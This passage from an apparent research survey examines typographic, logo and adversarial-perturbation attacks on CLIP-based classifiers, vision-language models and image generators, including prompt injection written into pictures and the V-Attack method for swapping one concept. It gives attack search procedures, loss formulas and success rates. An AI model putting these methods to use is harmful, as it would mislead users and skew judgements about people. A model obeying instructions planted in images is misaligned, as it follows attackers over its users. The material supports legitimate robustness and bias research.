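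CLIP also associates the watermark with cartons, probably because web collections such as LAION contain watermarked cartons too. In Li and colleagues' tests, the watermark raised the accuracy of three CLIP models on cartons by 12 to 16 points. But across all the test images, the average probability of "carton" rose by no more than 0.03 points. The watermark seems to change CLIP's answer only when the image already resembles a carton, so an attacker who wants CLIP to mislabel a goldfish needs a stronger cue.

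### How web captions tie symbols to people

A logo can help CLIP match an image to its caption, just as visible words can. If the logo of a pension provider often appears beside captions about older people, the logo becomes evidence for "elderly", even in a picture without an older person.

*Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* measures how much the match between an image and its caption depends on words written in the image. When the researchers painted over the text in LAION images, the average similarity between image and caption fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Painting over similar patches in random places lowered it only to 0.326. LAION's makers had used OpenAI's CLIP to discard pairs with a similarity below 0.28. This filter, like the similar one on CommonPool, probably favoured captions that repeat visible words.

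### Logos and adjectives

Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues at Boston University searched for such associations systematically in *SLANT* (2024). From CC12M, a public dataset of about 12 million captioned web images, they used CLIP to pick out the roughly 87,000 images most similar to descriptions of logos. They pasted each of these graphics into the corner of test photographs, counted how often the model then chose a target label, and kept the 50 graphics with the highest counts. One of the researchers removed any that depicted the target, such as a drawing of a traffic light when the target label was "traffic light".

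For photographs of faces, the labels were about a dozen pairs of opposite adjectives, such as "greedy" and "generous". An Adidas logo made a model classify a person as greedy. On two face datasets, CLIP's rate of choosing the negative adjective approached 100% as the researchers added up to four selected logos to each picture. Random logos from the same collection made little difference.

The bias is the change that the logo causes in the model's answer, rather than either answer on its own. The researchers searched thousands of graphics for the ones with the strongest effect, so the result is not evidence that ordinary logos make CLIP's judgements of people more negative, or that Adidas is associated with greed on the web.

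The logos also changed LLaVA's answers when it was asked whether the person was greedy or generous. Qraitem and colleagues had selected them using only LLaVA's CLIP encoder, so the language model did not fully correct for the logos' effect on the encoder.

### Searching for words and graphics

In *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025) extended the search from logos to words and turned it into a general attack. They call any word or graphic used in this attack an artifact. They used text-recognition software to sort the 87,000 graphics into those with writing and those without, then took the writing itself as a third group, plain words. They discarded words that exactly matched a class name, since those would only repeat earlier typographic attacks.

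The next step scores each artifact a against a target class c*. The program pastes the artifact at random positions on n images that belong to other classes and computes

P(a) = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[ f(xᵢ ⊕ a) = c* ]

Here f is the model and xᵢ ⊕ a is image i with artifact a pasted on. P(a) is the share of images that the artifact moves into the target class. The program then compares positions for only the best artifacts, so it doesn't have to try every artifact in every position. The top centre worked best. The attacker needs the model's outputs but not its gradients.

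Ten images per class were enough, and the measured success rate soon levelled off as the researchers added more. A rough calculation shows why a high score on ten images is very unlikely to come from a weak artifact. If all 87,000 artifacts moved an image into the target class only 10% of the time, and images behave independently, the chance that any of them would succeed on nine or more of ten images is below one in 1,000. If they all succeeded 30% of the time, though, about a dozen would reach that score by luck. The final success rates therefore have to come from new images, and the researchers used a separate test set.

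### What the search found

The table lists some of the artifacts that moved images into each class.

| Target | Words | Graphics |
|---|---|---|
| Senior | "senors", "Retirement" | Medical symbols, retirement imagery |
| Child | "KID", "CHID" | A paediatric practice's logo |
| Man | "Mr", "Father" | Moustaches |
| Smiling | "Small" | "Happy Bakery Cafe", "Smile!" |
| Japan | "J^P^N", "katsu" | Red-and-white designs, a "Japan Cloud" logo |
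| Boeing | "BING" | Basketball teams' logos |
| Airbus | "ABUS" | Airbus's own logo, a Wi-Fi icon |

Some of these words, such as "Senors", resemble "senior" only in spelling, and others, such as "Retirement", are related to it only in meaning. This fits the earlier evidence that CLIP's encoder responds to both spelling and meaning. A defender who blocks the class names would stop neither kind of word.

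But some of the associations in the table are not spurious. The Airbus logo is good evidence of an Airbus, and "KID" is another word for "child". The filter removed only exact matches among the plain words, so some graphics still contain the target's name or, like "Smile!", nearly do. This attack therefore succeeds partly because it repeats the older typographic attack with a synonym or a typing error.

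The label "Japan" comes from Country211, a dataset of photographs labelled by the country where they were taken. The experiment therefore shows that a red-and-white design can change the country that a model assigns to a scene. It did not test whether the same design changes the nationality that a model assigns to a person, although that seems likely.

Graphics without writing may still influence models that generate text through the words those models associate with them. *Vision Language Models Map Logos to Text via Semantic Entanglement* (2025) finds that such models often report text in logos that contain only symbols, even after the researchers flip, rotate or blur them. A few directions in the projector's output account for much of the effect, and suppressing them reduced accuracy only slightly. These directions can't explain the results on CLIP, which has no projector.

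### Separating the artifact from what it covers

A sticker over a smile could make a model miss the smile whatever is printed on it. To exclude such cases, Qraitem and colleagues covered the same area of each picture with a plain mask and kept only the pictures that the model still classified correctly. If c is the correct class and mask(xᵢ) the masked picture, the attack success rate (ASR) is

ASR = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[ f(xᵢ ⊕ a) = c* and f(mask(xᵢ)) = c ]

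where N counts only the pictures that passed the masking test. The mask has the same purpose as the blank notes in Westerhoff and colleagues' photographs, and it makes the measure stricter than simply counting wrong answers.

A plain patch contains no shapes or letters, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of "senors" from the effect of adding any word. Random words would be a better control. The test on random logos in *SLANT* partly addresses this problem. So does the requirement that the model give one particular wrong answer, because a distracting but meaningless word would be unlikely to produce "senior" every time.

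### How often the attack worked

The paper describes five tasks on four datasets, although its abstract mentions five datasets. The tasks were gender and age on FairFace, smiling on CelebA, aircraft on FGVC Aircraft and countries on Country211. The models were CLIP, SigLIP and LLaVA. Their encoders had three designs and two main sources of training data. Each artifact was about a tenth the size of the image.

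Success rates reached 90%. Used alone, plain words worked best, followed by graphics with writing and then graphics without writing. Combining a word with a graphic worked better than either alone, with success rates close to 100% in some cases. Many combinations of model and task gave lower rates. Artifacts were less effective when they were smaller or more transparent, and this reduced the effect of graphics without writing the most.

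The attacks ranked differently when the task was to find the right caption for a photograph. Graphics with writing succeeded 83.4% of the time, compared with 63.8% for graphics without writing and 63.4% for plain words, according to Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025) in *Supplementary for Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*.

Qraitem and colleagues report in conference slides that the words they found work better than earlier typographic attacks. A misspelling can be more effective than the target's correct name because their search picks the best of many words for each target, while the older attack uses only the name.

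CLIP was the most vulnerable of the three kinds of model. Qraitem and colleagues suggest that LLaVA did better because its makers trained it further on cleaner data. Its language model could also have helped, as larger language models seemed to do against handwritten notes. The team also found that larger encoders were more vulnerable to words, and attribute this to their ability to read better. However, the largest encoder they tested, ViT-L/14, also divides the image into the smallest patches, which may be the cause instead, as it seemed to be with the handwritten notes.

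Tasks about people were easier to attack than those about aircraft or countries. The researchers say this is because web text often accompanies pictures of people, and because recognizing an aircraft depends more on fine visual detail. The number of possible answers may also matter. A model deciding whether a person is smiling or frowning has only two labels to choose from, whereas Country211 covers 211 countries and territories.

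Artifacts found on one model still worked on another with up to 90% success, so an attacker could target the second model without computing any perturbation. Success dropped most when the second model was SigLIP, but it remained substantial. Such transfer would be expected if the association comes from web data the models share. The experiment did not include closed assistants, whose training data may differ more.

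### Describing the artifact in the prompt

For CLIP, the defence adds a description of the artifact to every candidate label. Cheng, Xiao and colleagues had done this for typographic attacks, changing "a photo of a dog" to "a photo of a dog with cat written on it". When every label includes the written word, that word biases CLIP less towards one label. For graphics, Qraitem and colleagues used a captioning model to write a neutral description, such as "a yellow sign with a black hazard symbol". For LLaVA, they asked the model to describe any text or graphics in the image.

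This lowered success rates by up to 15% compared with ordinary prompts. If that is a proportional reduction, an attack that had worked 90% of the time would still work at least 76% of the time. Plain words remained the most effective artifacts, and success rates fell least for graphics without writing.

The defence works only if the system detects the artifact and describes the part of it that matters. That is feasible when the attacker writes the name of a class, because the defender knows the list of names, but much harder when the cue might be a colour scheme or a shape that nobody had linked to the target. A captioning model could accurately output "a red circle on a white background" without weakening the association with Japan, and might even strengthen it, since CLIP's text encoder may have learned the same link. If the detector misses the graphic, the prompt doesn't change.

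*SLANT* offers two defences that don't require a description. One averages the model's answers over ten crops, most of which leave out a logo in the corner. The other finds logos with a detector and masks them. Both helped, but the logos still boosted the negative adjectives. Masking also works only if the detector recognizes the cue as a logo.

### Attack or training bias

Qraitem and colleagues distinguish their artifacts from faint perturbations, which they describe as artificial noise designed with knowledge of how the network works. If Ilyas and colleagues are right that perturbations also use patterns that predict labels in the training data, the two are more alike than this description suggests. The clearer difference is that an artifact can occur by accident. For example, a 25-year-old volunteer wearing a pensioners' charity badge might be classified as elderly.

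A badge in a photograph becomes an attack when someone chooses it for its effect on the model. The weakness is a training bias whether or not the badge was chosen for that purpose, and a defence that looks only for signs of tampering would miss the volunteer's photograph. Masking every logo would cover both cases, but the model would then fail whenever a user asked about the logo.

Changing the training data would address the cause, but the usual filters do not remove misleading logos. DataComp, a more carefully selected collection than LAION, is filtered for image quality and a good match between image and caption, and models trained on it were only slightly more robust than those trained on LAION. Qraitem and colleagues propose captions that explain the logos in a picture, but they did not test this.

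Removing one association can also strengthen another. Li and colleagues found that the Chinese watermark raised the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 on cartons by 40 points, but raised it by 52 points in a version trained on restyled pictures to rely less on texture. Their method handles several shortcuts together, but users have to list the kinds of shortcut in advance and would need to update the list as brands change their advertising and the web changes with them.

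Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection*, added the logo of Getty Images, a photograph agency, to generated pictures that models had correctly identified as generated. On one dataset, GPT-5.4 then classified 59% of them as real and Claude Sonnet 5 classified 38% as real, compared with 4% and 6% when the added text was random. A photo agency's logo is some evidence that a picture is a photograph, so the association is worth keeping, but the models gave too much weight to something that anyone can paste on. To judge whether a picture is real, a model has to account for how easily the logo can be faked, and deleting its knowledge of Getty would not train it to do that.

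The simpler remedy for judgements such as "greedy" is not to make them from photographs. For age and other attributes that people do ask about, developers can use the search to audit a model before release. The search needs only a few labelled pictures per class, and developers can repeat it after each round of training to find associations that nobody thought to look for.

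## 2024 to 2026: how a planted concept reaches generated text and images

A classifier that misreads a picture gives one wrong label, but a generator writes a paragraph or draws a new picture based on the mistake. The planted concept can then appear in the output without the word, logo or perturbation that caused it. Image-to-image models make a new picture from an input picture, usually with a text prompt as well, so an attacker who alters the input picture can change what the model draws even when the user's prompt is ordinary.

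### From the encoder to the picture

Some image generators take in the input picture through CLIP's image encoder. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, described one of them, unCLIP, also known as DALL-E 2. The encoder turns the input into an embedding z, and a diffusion model draws a new picture guided by z. Diffusion models learn by undoing noise. Training mixes each picture x₀ with random noise ε,

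xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

and the model learns to predict the noise from the mixture. As the step number t rises, ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so the picture gradually disappears. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step. Many different pictures are possible at the start, and z steers the model towards those that CLIP would encode in a similar way.

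unCLIP uses z in two places. It adds a version of z to the vector that encodes the step number, and it puts four more vectors computed from z beside the tokens of the text prompt. Ramesh and colleagues blanked out z in 10% of training examples, so the model can also denoise without it. During generation, the program can then exaggerate the difference between the predictions with and without z. This technique, called guidance, improves picture quality, but it presumably exaggerates a planted concept along with everything else in z.

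*IP-Adapter* (2023) describes a way to add picture input to a generator that originally accepted only text. Such generators use cross-attention, in which each region of the unfinished picture draws on the parts of the prompt most relevant to it. IP-Adapter adds a second cross-attention for the features of the input picture. *StoryMaker* (2024) gives the combined formula:

Z_new = Attention(Q, Kₜ, Vₜ) + γ · Attention(Q, Kᵢ, Vᵢ)

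Q comes from the unfinished picture, Kₜ and Vₜ from the prompt, and Kᵢ and Vᵢ from the input picture's features. The weight γ sets how much the input picture influences the result.

Neither design includes a check that the features match the input picture. If a perturbation or a written word has moved the features towards "elderly", they push the new picture towards "elderly" at every step, and the resulting face can look as convincing as any other the model draws.

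### An apple that stayed an apple

Early evidence suggested that typographic attacks might not affect generated images. Ramesh and colleagues gave unCLIP a photograph of an apple with an "iPod" label on it. CLIP assigned a probability of 99.98% to "iPod" and 0.02% to "Granny Smith", but unCLIP still generated images of apples and never of an iPod.

The percentages exaggerate the label's advantage over the apple. With CLIP's usual scale factor of 100, they correspond to a difference in cosine similarity of only about 0.085. Classification uses only the embedding's similarity to a few text vectors, whereas the generator uses the whole embedding. Ramesh and colleagues found that they needed 319 independent directions to preserve nearly all the information in embeddings of 1,024 numbers, so an embedding can easily hold information about both the apple and the label.

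Some information about the apple may also have bypassed the embedding. Ramesh and colleagues make variations of a picture from z and a noise pattern computed from the same picture. The noise pattern holds the details that z leaves out. If they made the apple pictures this way, it may have helped to preserve the fruit.

An iPod would also have had to replace the apple, whereas a hat can be added to a head without removing anything. Attacks may therefore work better when they add something to a scene, or change a detail the input leaves open, than when they have to remove the main object.

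### Written words on celebrity portraits

In *Not Just Text*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tested written words on a much larger scale. They took 1,000 high-resolution portraits from a public dataset of celebrity faces, added words to them, and published the resulting 37,000 images as the VMT-IGMs dataset. They gave the images to unCLIP and to three generators with IP-Adapter: Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX.1-dev. The main prompt specified only the look of a faded analogue photograph.

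They measured the effect by calculating the CLIP score (here, the cosine similarity times 100) between each generated picture and the added word. They compared these scores with those of pictures generated from the unaltered portraits. The table gives the averages for two of the words.

| Generator | "Asian": no word | Visible | Nearly invisible | "African": no word | Visible | Nearly invisible |
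|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| unCLIP | 18.27 | 22.34 | 19.52 | 16.96 | 22.08 | 18.77 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 17.60 | 21.67 | 18.20 | 16.44 | 21.43 | 17.23 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 19.53 | 21.70 | 19.93 | 17.52 | 20.14 | 18.01 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 17.79 | 20.32 | 19.17 | 17.21 | 19.33 | 18.83 |
| Average | 18.30 | 21.51 | 19.20 | 17.03 | 20.74 | 18.21 |

The visible words raised the score on every generator, by 3.21 points on average for "Asian" and 3.71 for "African". With a second prompt, which asked for a youthful figure on a stage, the average increases were 3.47 and 3.79.

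For the nearly invisible version, the researchers put very dark grey letters inside black borders at the top and bottom of the portrait. This raised the average scores by 0.90 and 1.18. The paper uses the same baseline scores for visible and nearly invisible words, so it apparently has no control with empty black borders, and part of these small increases could come from the borders.

Nearly invisible words had more than half the effect of visible ones on FLUX.1-dev, but less than a fifth on Stable Diffusion XL. With the word "hat", the score rose by 3.55 points on FLUX.1-dev and changed by less than 0.4 on the other three generators. A newer and better generator is therefore not necessarily safer, although the experiment can't show whether the difference comes from the generator or its adapter.

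Text size mattered more than position. Four copies of "hat" in 10-point type had no effect on average, but they raised the score by 4.15 in 15-point type and by 5.24 in 25-point type. The portraits were 1,024 pixels wide, and CLIP encoders usually shrink their input to a few hundred pixels, so the smallest letters probably became illegible. A single large "hat" had about three quarters of the effect of four.

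### Generators that encode pixels with an autoencoder

Stable Diffusion 3 can take in a picture without CLIP's image encoder. It uses an autoencoder, in which one network compresses the picture into a smaller grid of numbers and another rebuilds it. An autoencoder learns to reproduce pictures rather than to match them with captions, so its training doesn't push it to encode the written word "hat" and a picture of a hat similarly. To generate a new picture, the program adds noise to the compressed grid and then removes it, using the prompt as a guide.

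*Not Just Text* reports that the words had almost no effect on this model's CLIP scores, as would be expected if the planted concept normally enters through CLIP's image encoder. But an autoencoder is good at copying, and CLIP would have detected any letters copied into the new picture, which would have raised the score. The added noise must have destroyed most of the lettering. The result may depend partly on how much noise the researchers added, and a run with less noise would better test whether the design itself protects the model.

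The researchers also tried Emu2, a generator that combines a CLIP-style image encoder with a language model. The words "hat" and "flower" affected its pictures too, but the paper shows this only with examples.

### What a higher CLIP score means

The same sensitivity to writing makes CLIP a poor measure of this attack. If a generator copied the word "African" onto an otherwise unchanged portrait, the score would rise although the person looked the same. In the web images that *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* examined, removing the writing lowered the score by about 3 points more, on the scale used here, than painting over random patches did. Copied writing could account for most of an increase of 3 or 4 points, although a single word may affect the score differently from a full caption.

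Copying the letters is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The three nouns tested gained 5.3 points on average, and the three adjectives only 1.2. If the generators had only copied the letters, both kinds of word should have gained similar amounts, because CLIP can read "tired" as well as "hat". A generator can easily draw a hat, but a tired face is subtler, and the portrait already has an expression. However, CLIP may also respond more strongly to printed nouns than to printed adjectives, so this argument isn't conclusive.

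One way to reduce the problem, shown in *Scendi Score* (2024), is to remove from each image's embedding the direction that corresponds to a description of the overlaid writing, and then compare what is left. Painting over any writing in the generated pictures before scoring them would be simpler. *Not Just Text* does not report using either method.

Even without this problem, the score would be a weak measure of demographic change. *EvalGIM* (2024), a library of evaluation tools, warns that CLIP score may reward more stereotypical depictions. A picture could score higher for "African" because of stereotyped clothing or scenery, with no change to the face. An average also doesn't show how many portraits changed. The paper's categories are debatable too, since it lists "Muslim" as a neutral word, like "hat", rather than as an identity word, like "Asian" and "African".

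Studies of ordinary bias often look at the people in the pictures instead. For example, *Holistic Evaluation of Text-To-Image Models* (2023) generates eight pictures for each prompt and assesses gender bias across them. The equivalent for the portraits would be to compare the share of outputs in which observers thought the person's apparent ethnicity had changed, with and without the added word.

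### Counting what newer generators draw

In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) assessed newer generators in this way, but without an attacker. They took 84 portraits, balanced by race, gender and age, and had three open editing models apply 20 prompts to each. The prompts asked for changes such as making the person a doctor or a wheelchair user, and none asked for a change of race, gender or skin tone. Two vision-language models then scored the 5,040 results.

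The editors lightened the skin in 62–71% of the pictures. They did so in 72–75% of pictures of Indian and Black people, 54% of those of East Asian people and 44% of those of White people. The person's apparent race changed in 14% of edits of Indian people and 1% of edits of White people.

The shares may be too high, because human raters scored the lightening lower than the models did. On a scale where 3 means no change, the models' average scores for a sample of 500 pictures were between 3.46 and 3.64, while the human raters' averages were between 3.18 and 3.22. The human raters confirmed that the change in skin tone differed by race. An experiment with planted words therefore needs a control in which the generator edits the unaltered portrait, as *Not Just Text* has, to separate the effect of the attack from changes the generator makes anyway.

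*Generate "Normal", Edit Poisoned* (Sun, Hon and colleagues, 2026) reports a count of attacked outputs for newer commercial generators, but the planted concepts are logos. It covers users who generate a picture with one service and edit it with another. The attacker runs the first service and hides a faint logo in the picture. When the user asks the second service to add a car, for example, the new car may have a Mercedes-Benz badge.

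The pixels in the logo differed from their surroundings by only 2 steps out of 255, and the attacker computed no gradients. After editing, logos appeared on the relevant object in 52.3% of the pictures from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 36.5% of those from GPT Image 1.5, compared with 2.7% without the attack. A vision-language model checked each output for a visible logo, which is more direct than using an average CLIP score.

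These rates come from favourable conditions. The researchers chose editing prompts that suited each logo, and the attacker's service added instructions to the user's prompt to give the picture a large, plain background. The attack succeeded far less often in more complex pictures. In one test, the Mercedes-Benz logo appeared 45% of the time when the user asked for a car but only 4% of the time for a bag.

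That difference fits the apple example. A request for a car doesn't specify the make, so even a faint logo can determine it, whereas a clearly visible apple is hard to interpret as an iPod. A portrait shows a particular face, but a prompt for a faded photograph doesn't require the generator to preserve that face's features. How much a word such as "African" can change probably depends on how much of the face the generator keeps.

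### Instructions written into the picture

Text in an image can also give the model an instruction. In *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025) added a sentence to each of 2,000 pictures telling the model to answer a certain kind of question with one chosen word. They then asked what object the picture showed, what colour something was, how many of something there were, or which item was largest. An attack counted as a success only if the model's entire answer was the chosen word.

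The table gives success rates for two words, including the rates when the user's question began with an instruction to ignore the text in the image. The commercial models received a smaller selection of pictures.

| Model | "African" | With ignore instruction | "Asian" | With ignore instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6, 7B to 34B | 0% | 0% | 0–0.1% | 0% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 72B | 71.7% | 24.2% | 75.4% | 25.5% |
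| InternVL-2.5, 8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| InternVL-2.5, 38B | 3.5% | 0.3% | 8.2% | 1.2% |
| InternVL-2.5, 78B | 1.6% | 0.1% | 4.0% | 0.1% |
| Ovis-2, 8B | 26.7% | 0% | 10.3% | 0% |
| Ovis-2, 16B | 56.1% | 0% | 49.8% | 0% |
| Ovis-2, 34B | 18.3% | 0% | 24.6% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 0.1% | 0% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72B | 86.6% | 29.6% | 87.0% | 23.4% |
| GPT-4o | 19.0% | 0.5% | 16.4% | 0% |
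| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 40.0% | 46.5% | 27.5% |

Most of the small models almost never obeyed the instruction in the picture, although they could usually repeat it correctly when Cheng and colleagues asked them to. The larger LLaVA and Qwen models were far more vulnerable, whereas larger language models had generally coped better with handwritten notes. A capable model can recognize a note reading "taxi" as irrelevant, but these models have learned to follow instructions. Vulnerability didn't always rise with size, though, since the largest Ovis and InternVL models obeyed less often than the middle-sized ones.

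A blunter instruction raised the success rate to 93% on Qwen2.5-VL-72B but lowered it to 1% or less on all three Ovis models. A low rate in the table may therefore mean only that the wording used there worked poorly on that model.

It is doubtful that these results show a planted concept. The model may have read the picture correctly and then followed an instruction it should have ignored. The output also isn't biased in the ordinary sense. A user who asks what colour a car is and gets the answer "African" will notice that the answer is absurd. Single words without an instruction had little effect in this test, but the exact-match rule would miss a longer answer slanted by the added word. Measuring bias would require asking about people and comparing whole answers with and without the added text.

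GPT-4o followed the same kind of instruction 76.5% of the time when the required answer was "unknown", four times as often as when it was "African". Its training may have made it less likely to answer with words for ethnic groups, or it may have followed the instruction more often because "unknown" is at least a possible answer to a question about a picture.

### Telling the model to ignore the text

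The instruction to ignore text helped every model that had been vulnerable when writing answers. It stopped the attack completely on the Ovis models and almost completely on GPT-4o, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet still answered "African" 40% of the time.

In *Not Just Text*, adding the prefix "ignore text" to the prompt barely helped the image generators, and the average CLIP scores stayed about as high as before. In the 2025 study, which also put written instructions into portraits, the average score for "African" across the four generators was 20.85 without the prefix and 20.87 with it. For "Asian", it fell from 21.25 to 20.85.

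The generators' designs suggest why. A language model processes the prompt as an instruction and can apply it to text in the picture. In IP-Adapter, the prompt and the picture enter through separate terms, and the words "ignore text" change only the prompt's term. The image encoder never receives the prompt, so Kᵢ and Vᵢ, which carry the planted concept, stay the same. The generator was also trained on captions, which describe pictures and rarely include instructions to ignore something.

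The evidence on whether generators that work more like assistants do better is limited to examples. ByteDance's Dreamina and the image generator that the paper calls GPT-4 followed the written instructions despite the prefix, though single words affected them less. Midjourney and GPT-4o resisted the attack in this task even without the prefix.

A prompt that describes what should stay the same may work better than one that says what to ignore. Seo and colleagues added descriptions of the person's skin tone, face and hair to the prompts for FLUX.2-dev. They report that the score for change of race fell by 1.48 points for Black people, 1.23 for Indian people and 0.06 for White people. These figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, because the reductions for the seven equally represented groups average 0.87. The average score without the descriptions was 1.62 and the lowest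 possible score is 1, so the average could fall by at most 0.62. It is plausible that the descriptions reduce changes of race, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and the test included no planted words.

### Bias that needs no attacker

A vision-language model can also give biased answers about a picture nobody has tampered with. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured this in *GenderBias-VL* with generated pictures of people at work. An image editor changed each person's apparent gender while keeping much of the rest of the picture. The model then chose between two occupations, such as chief executive and executive secretary, one held mostly by men and the other mostly by women according to US labour statistics.

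For a mostly male occupation m and a mostly female occupation f, the bias is

B = ½ · [ (P(m | man) − P(m | woman)) − (P(f | man) − P(f | woman)) ]

The first difference comes from pictures of occupation m and the second from pictures of occupation f. B is positive when the model links m with men and f with women more than the reverse.

The benchmark has 34,581 pairs of questions on 177 occupations. Across 15 open models, the average size of B was 3.09 percentage points in tests that changed the gender in the picture, the question or both. When only the picture changed, the average was about 3.2 points. B was far larger for some pairs of occupations. In the most biased model for each pair, it reached 37 points for dentist and dental hygienist, 34 for chief executive and executive secretary, and 25 for aircraft pilot and flight attendant.

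The average includes models that could hardly do the task. LLaVA-1.5-7B, for example, was right only 52% of the time and usually chose an option by its position in the list, so the picture could have little influence on its answers. More accurate models tended to be more biased. But Xiao and colleagues average the absolute values of B, so chance differences between pictures also count as bias. The image editor may also have changed more than gender, a problem familiar from the edited faces of 2019.

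GPT-4o and Gemini-Pro also showed bias in a smaller test on the ten most biased pairs of occupations. Gemini-Pro's bias was nearly three times as large as GPT-4o's.

Much of this bias seems to come from the language model. For the same occupations, the bias from changing the picture correlated strongly with the bias from changing the question (0.77 on average), but the biases of the CLIP-style encoders correlated only weakly with those of the full models that used them (0.26). An attacker might therefore only need a perturbation that makes the encoder represent a man as a woman, and the language model could then supply "secretary" from its own associations. Xiao and colleagues did not test perturbations, but their edited pictures show that changing the apparent gender alone can change the model's answer.

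A picture of a person can bias a model's answer even when the question is not about that person. *Unveiling the "Fairness Seesaw"* (2025) reports that LLaVA-1.6-13B gave far fewer fair answers when it received a picture of only a man or only a woman than when it received text alone, and more of its answers favoured the gender shown. With pictures of both, its answers were fairer than with text alone. An attacker could therefore influence a judgement by choosing an ordinary, unaltered photograph.

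These biases are much smaller on average than the 87% success rate of injected instructions, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because the biases are changes in the probability of a plausible answer, while the success rate is how often a model outputs a required word. Someone who asked a single question would not notice a shift of a few points, but it could affect many people if an employer or a website used the model on thousands of photographs.

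### When a description becomes a new picture

Text and image generation can also be chained, with one model describing a picture and another drawing a new one from the description. In *The Describe-Then-Generate Bottleneck*, Kodathala and Vunnam (2025) examined what is lost in this process. They generated 150 pictures from prompts, had Gemini 2.5 Flash describe each one, and used the same image generator to make a second picture from each description.

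The second pictures differed substantially from the first in 99.3% of cases by a neural-network measure of visual similarity, and in 91.5% by a measure of structure. These figures overstate the effect of the description because image generators produce a different picture each time, even from the same prompt. Kodathala and Vunnam did not compare pairs of pictures generated from the original prompt, which would have shown how much of the difference is due to chance.

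Both measures compare visual details, but a concept can survive even when those details are lost. One of the pictures, a parody of a film poster, had a title printed on it. The description quoted the title word for word, so it became part of the second generator's prompt. A word that an attacker had written on the picture could reach a generator in the same way, even one that doesn't use CLIP's image encoder.

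A text description of a picture would probably not preserve a faint perturbation, but it could include the mistake the perturbation causes. If the first model mistook a tank for an ambulance, it would describe an ambulance, and the second model would draw one. Kodathala and Vunnam did not test altered pictures, so how often this happens is unknown. When it does happen, the final picture contains neither the tank nor the perturbation, so an investigator would need the original input to find the attack.

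## Late 2025: changing one concept and leaving the rest

A user who uploads a photograph of a dog in a park will notice if the assistant describes a kitchen, but may not notice if it gets only the animal wrong. Embedding-matching attacks such as M-Attack can't easily produce such a small error because they shift the embedding of the whole image towards that of another picture. *V-Attack*, posted in November 2025 and presented in 2026 at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, describes a method that aims to change only one concept.

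To show that earlier attacks lacked control, the paper cites Li and colleagues for the claim that changing three concepts at once succeeded less than 10% of the time. Li and colleagues tested M-Attack on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5, and on average the models' descriptions contained every keyword for the target picture only 9% of the time. But M-Attack was trying to replace the whole scene, so the 9% measures how often the models described the whole new scene. It is only indirect evidence about changing three chosen things in a picture.

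### One object and its replacement

*V-Attack* defines a simpler task, the local semantic attack. The attacker chooses a source concept in the image and a target concept, then tries to make the model identify the source as the target. For example, the model should identify a banana as an apple but still correctly identify the desk and the telephone beside it. GPT-4o described one of the attacked photographs as an apple next to a black office telephone on a desk.

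The attacker supplies two short texts, such as "banana" and "apple", and doesn't need a picture of an apple. This is a little surprising because text targets transferred poorly in Zhao and colleagues' 2023 attack. But that attack moved the embedding of the whole image and used one encoder and no random crops.

### Queries, keys and values

The method depends on how a vision transformer, the usual design for a CLIP-style encoder, combines information. The encoder cuts the image into square patches (576 in CLIP's ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels) and represents each as a vector. It adds one more vector, the class token, which comes to summarize the whole image. These vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, each of which updates every patch's vector with information from the others.

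To do this, the block multiplies each patch's vector by three trained matrices. The results are a query q, which determines what the patch looks for, a key k, which determines which queries it matches, and a value v, the content it passes on. Patch i gives patch j the weight

Aᵢⱼ = softmax over j of ( qᵢ · kⱼ / √d )

where d is the length of the keys, and it receives the weighted sum

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

A patch on the dog's ear can therefore take in information about the grass and the fence. After many blocks, its final vector, the patch feature, describes much of the scene as well as the ear. An attacker who pushes that vector from "dog" towards "cat" also affects the other information it contains.

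V-Attack works on the values in the last block instead. Each value is computed from one patch's own vector, before that block mixes it with the rest. This can't fully explain why the values are more local, because the earlier blocks have already mixed the patches. The researchers point to a few positions in the patch features where the numbers are very large. The same positions stand out in the class token, so they probably carry information about the whole scene. They are much weaker in the values.

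In one example, the highest cosine similarity with the text "dog" was 0.28 for the value features and 0.22 for the patch features. For "horse", the peaks were 0.33 and 0.25. A difference of 0.06 is large for CLIP, where 0.02 can decide a label. The value features also matched the text most strongly on the animals, while the patch features matched it in scattered places.

The researchers also report that the entropy of the patch features, a measure of how evenly their activations are spread, drops in the middle layers while the entropy of the values stays high. This adds little evidence, because a few very large activations are enough to lower entropy. Running the same attack on both kinds of feature, as described below, gives more convincing evidence.

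### Finding the dog and moving it

V-Attack computes its perturbation on three CLIP encoders. At each step, it takes a random crop covering 75% to 100% of the image and extracts the value vectors from each encoder's last block. It then runs one extra round of attention, using these vectors as the queries, keys and values. This strengthens what related patches have in common.

Next, it looks for the patches that show the source concept. For each refined value ṽᵢ, it computes the cosine similarity sᵢ to the source text, after projecting both into CLIP's shared space. The threshold lies halfway between the extremes:

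τ = ½ ( maxᵢ sᵢ(source) + minᵢ sᵢ(source) )

If the similarities to "dog" ran from 0.04 to 0.28, for instance, the attack would select every patch above 0.16. It then changes the pixels to maximize

L = Σₖ Σᵢ [ sᵢ(target) − sᵢ(source) ]

where k runs over the three encoders and i only over the selected patches. The first term adds "cat" and the second removes "dog". PGD does the climbing, with 200 steps and a budget of 16/255.

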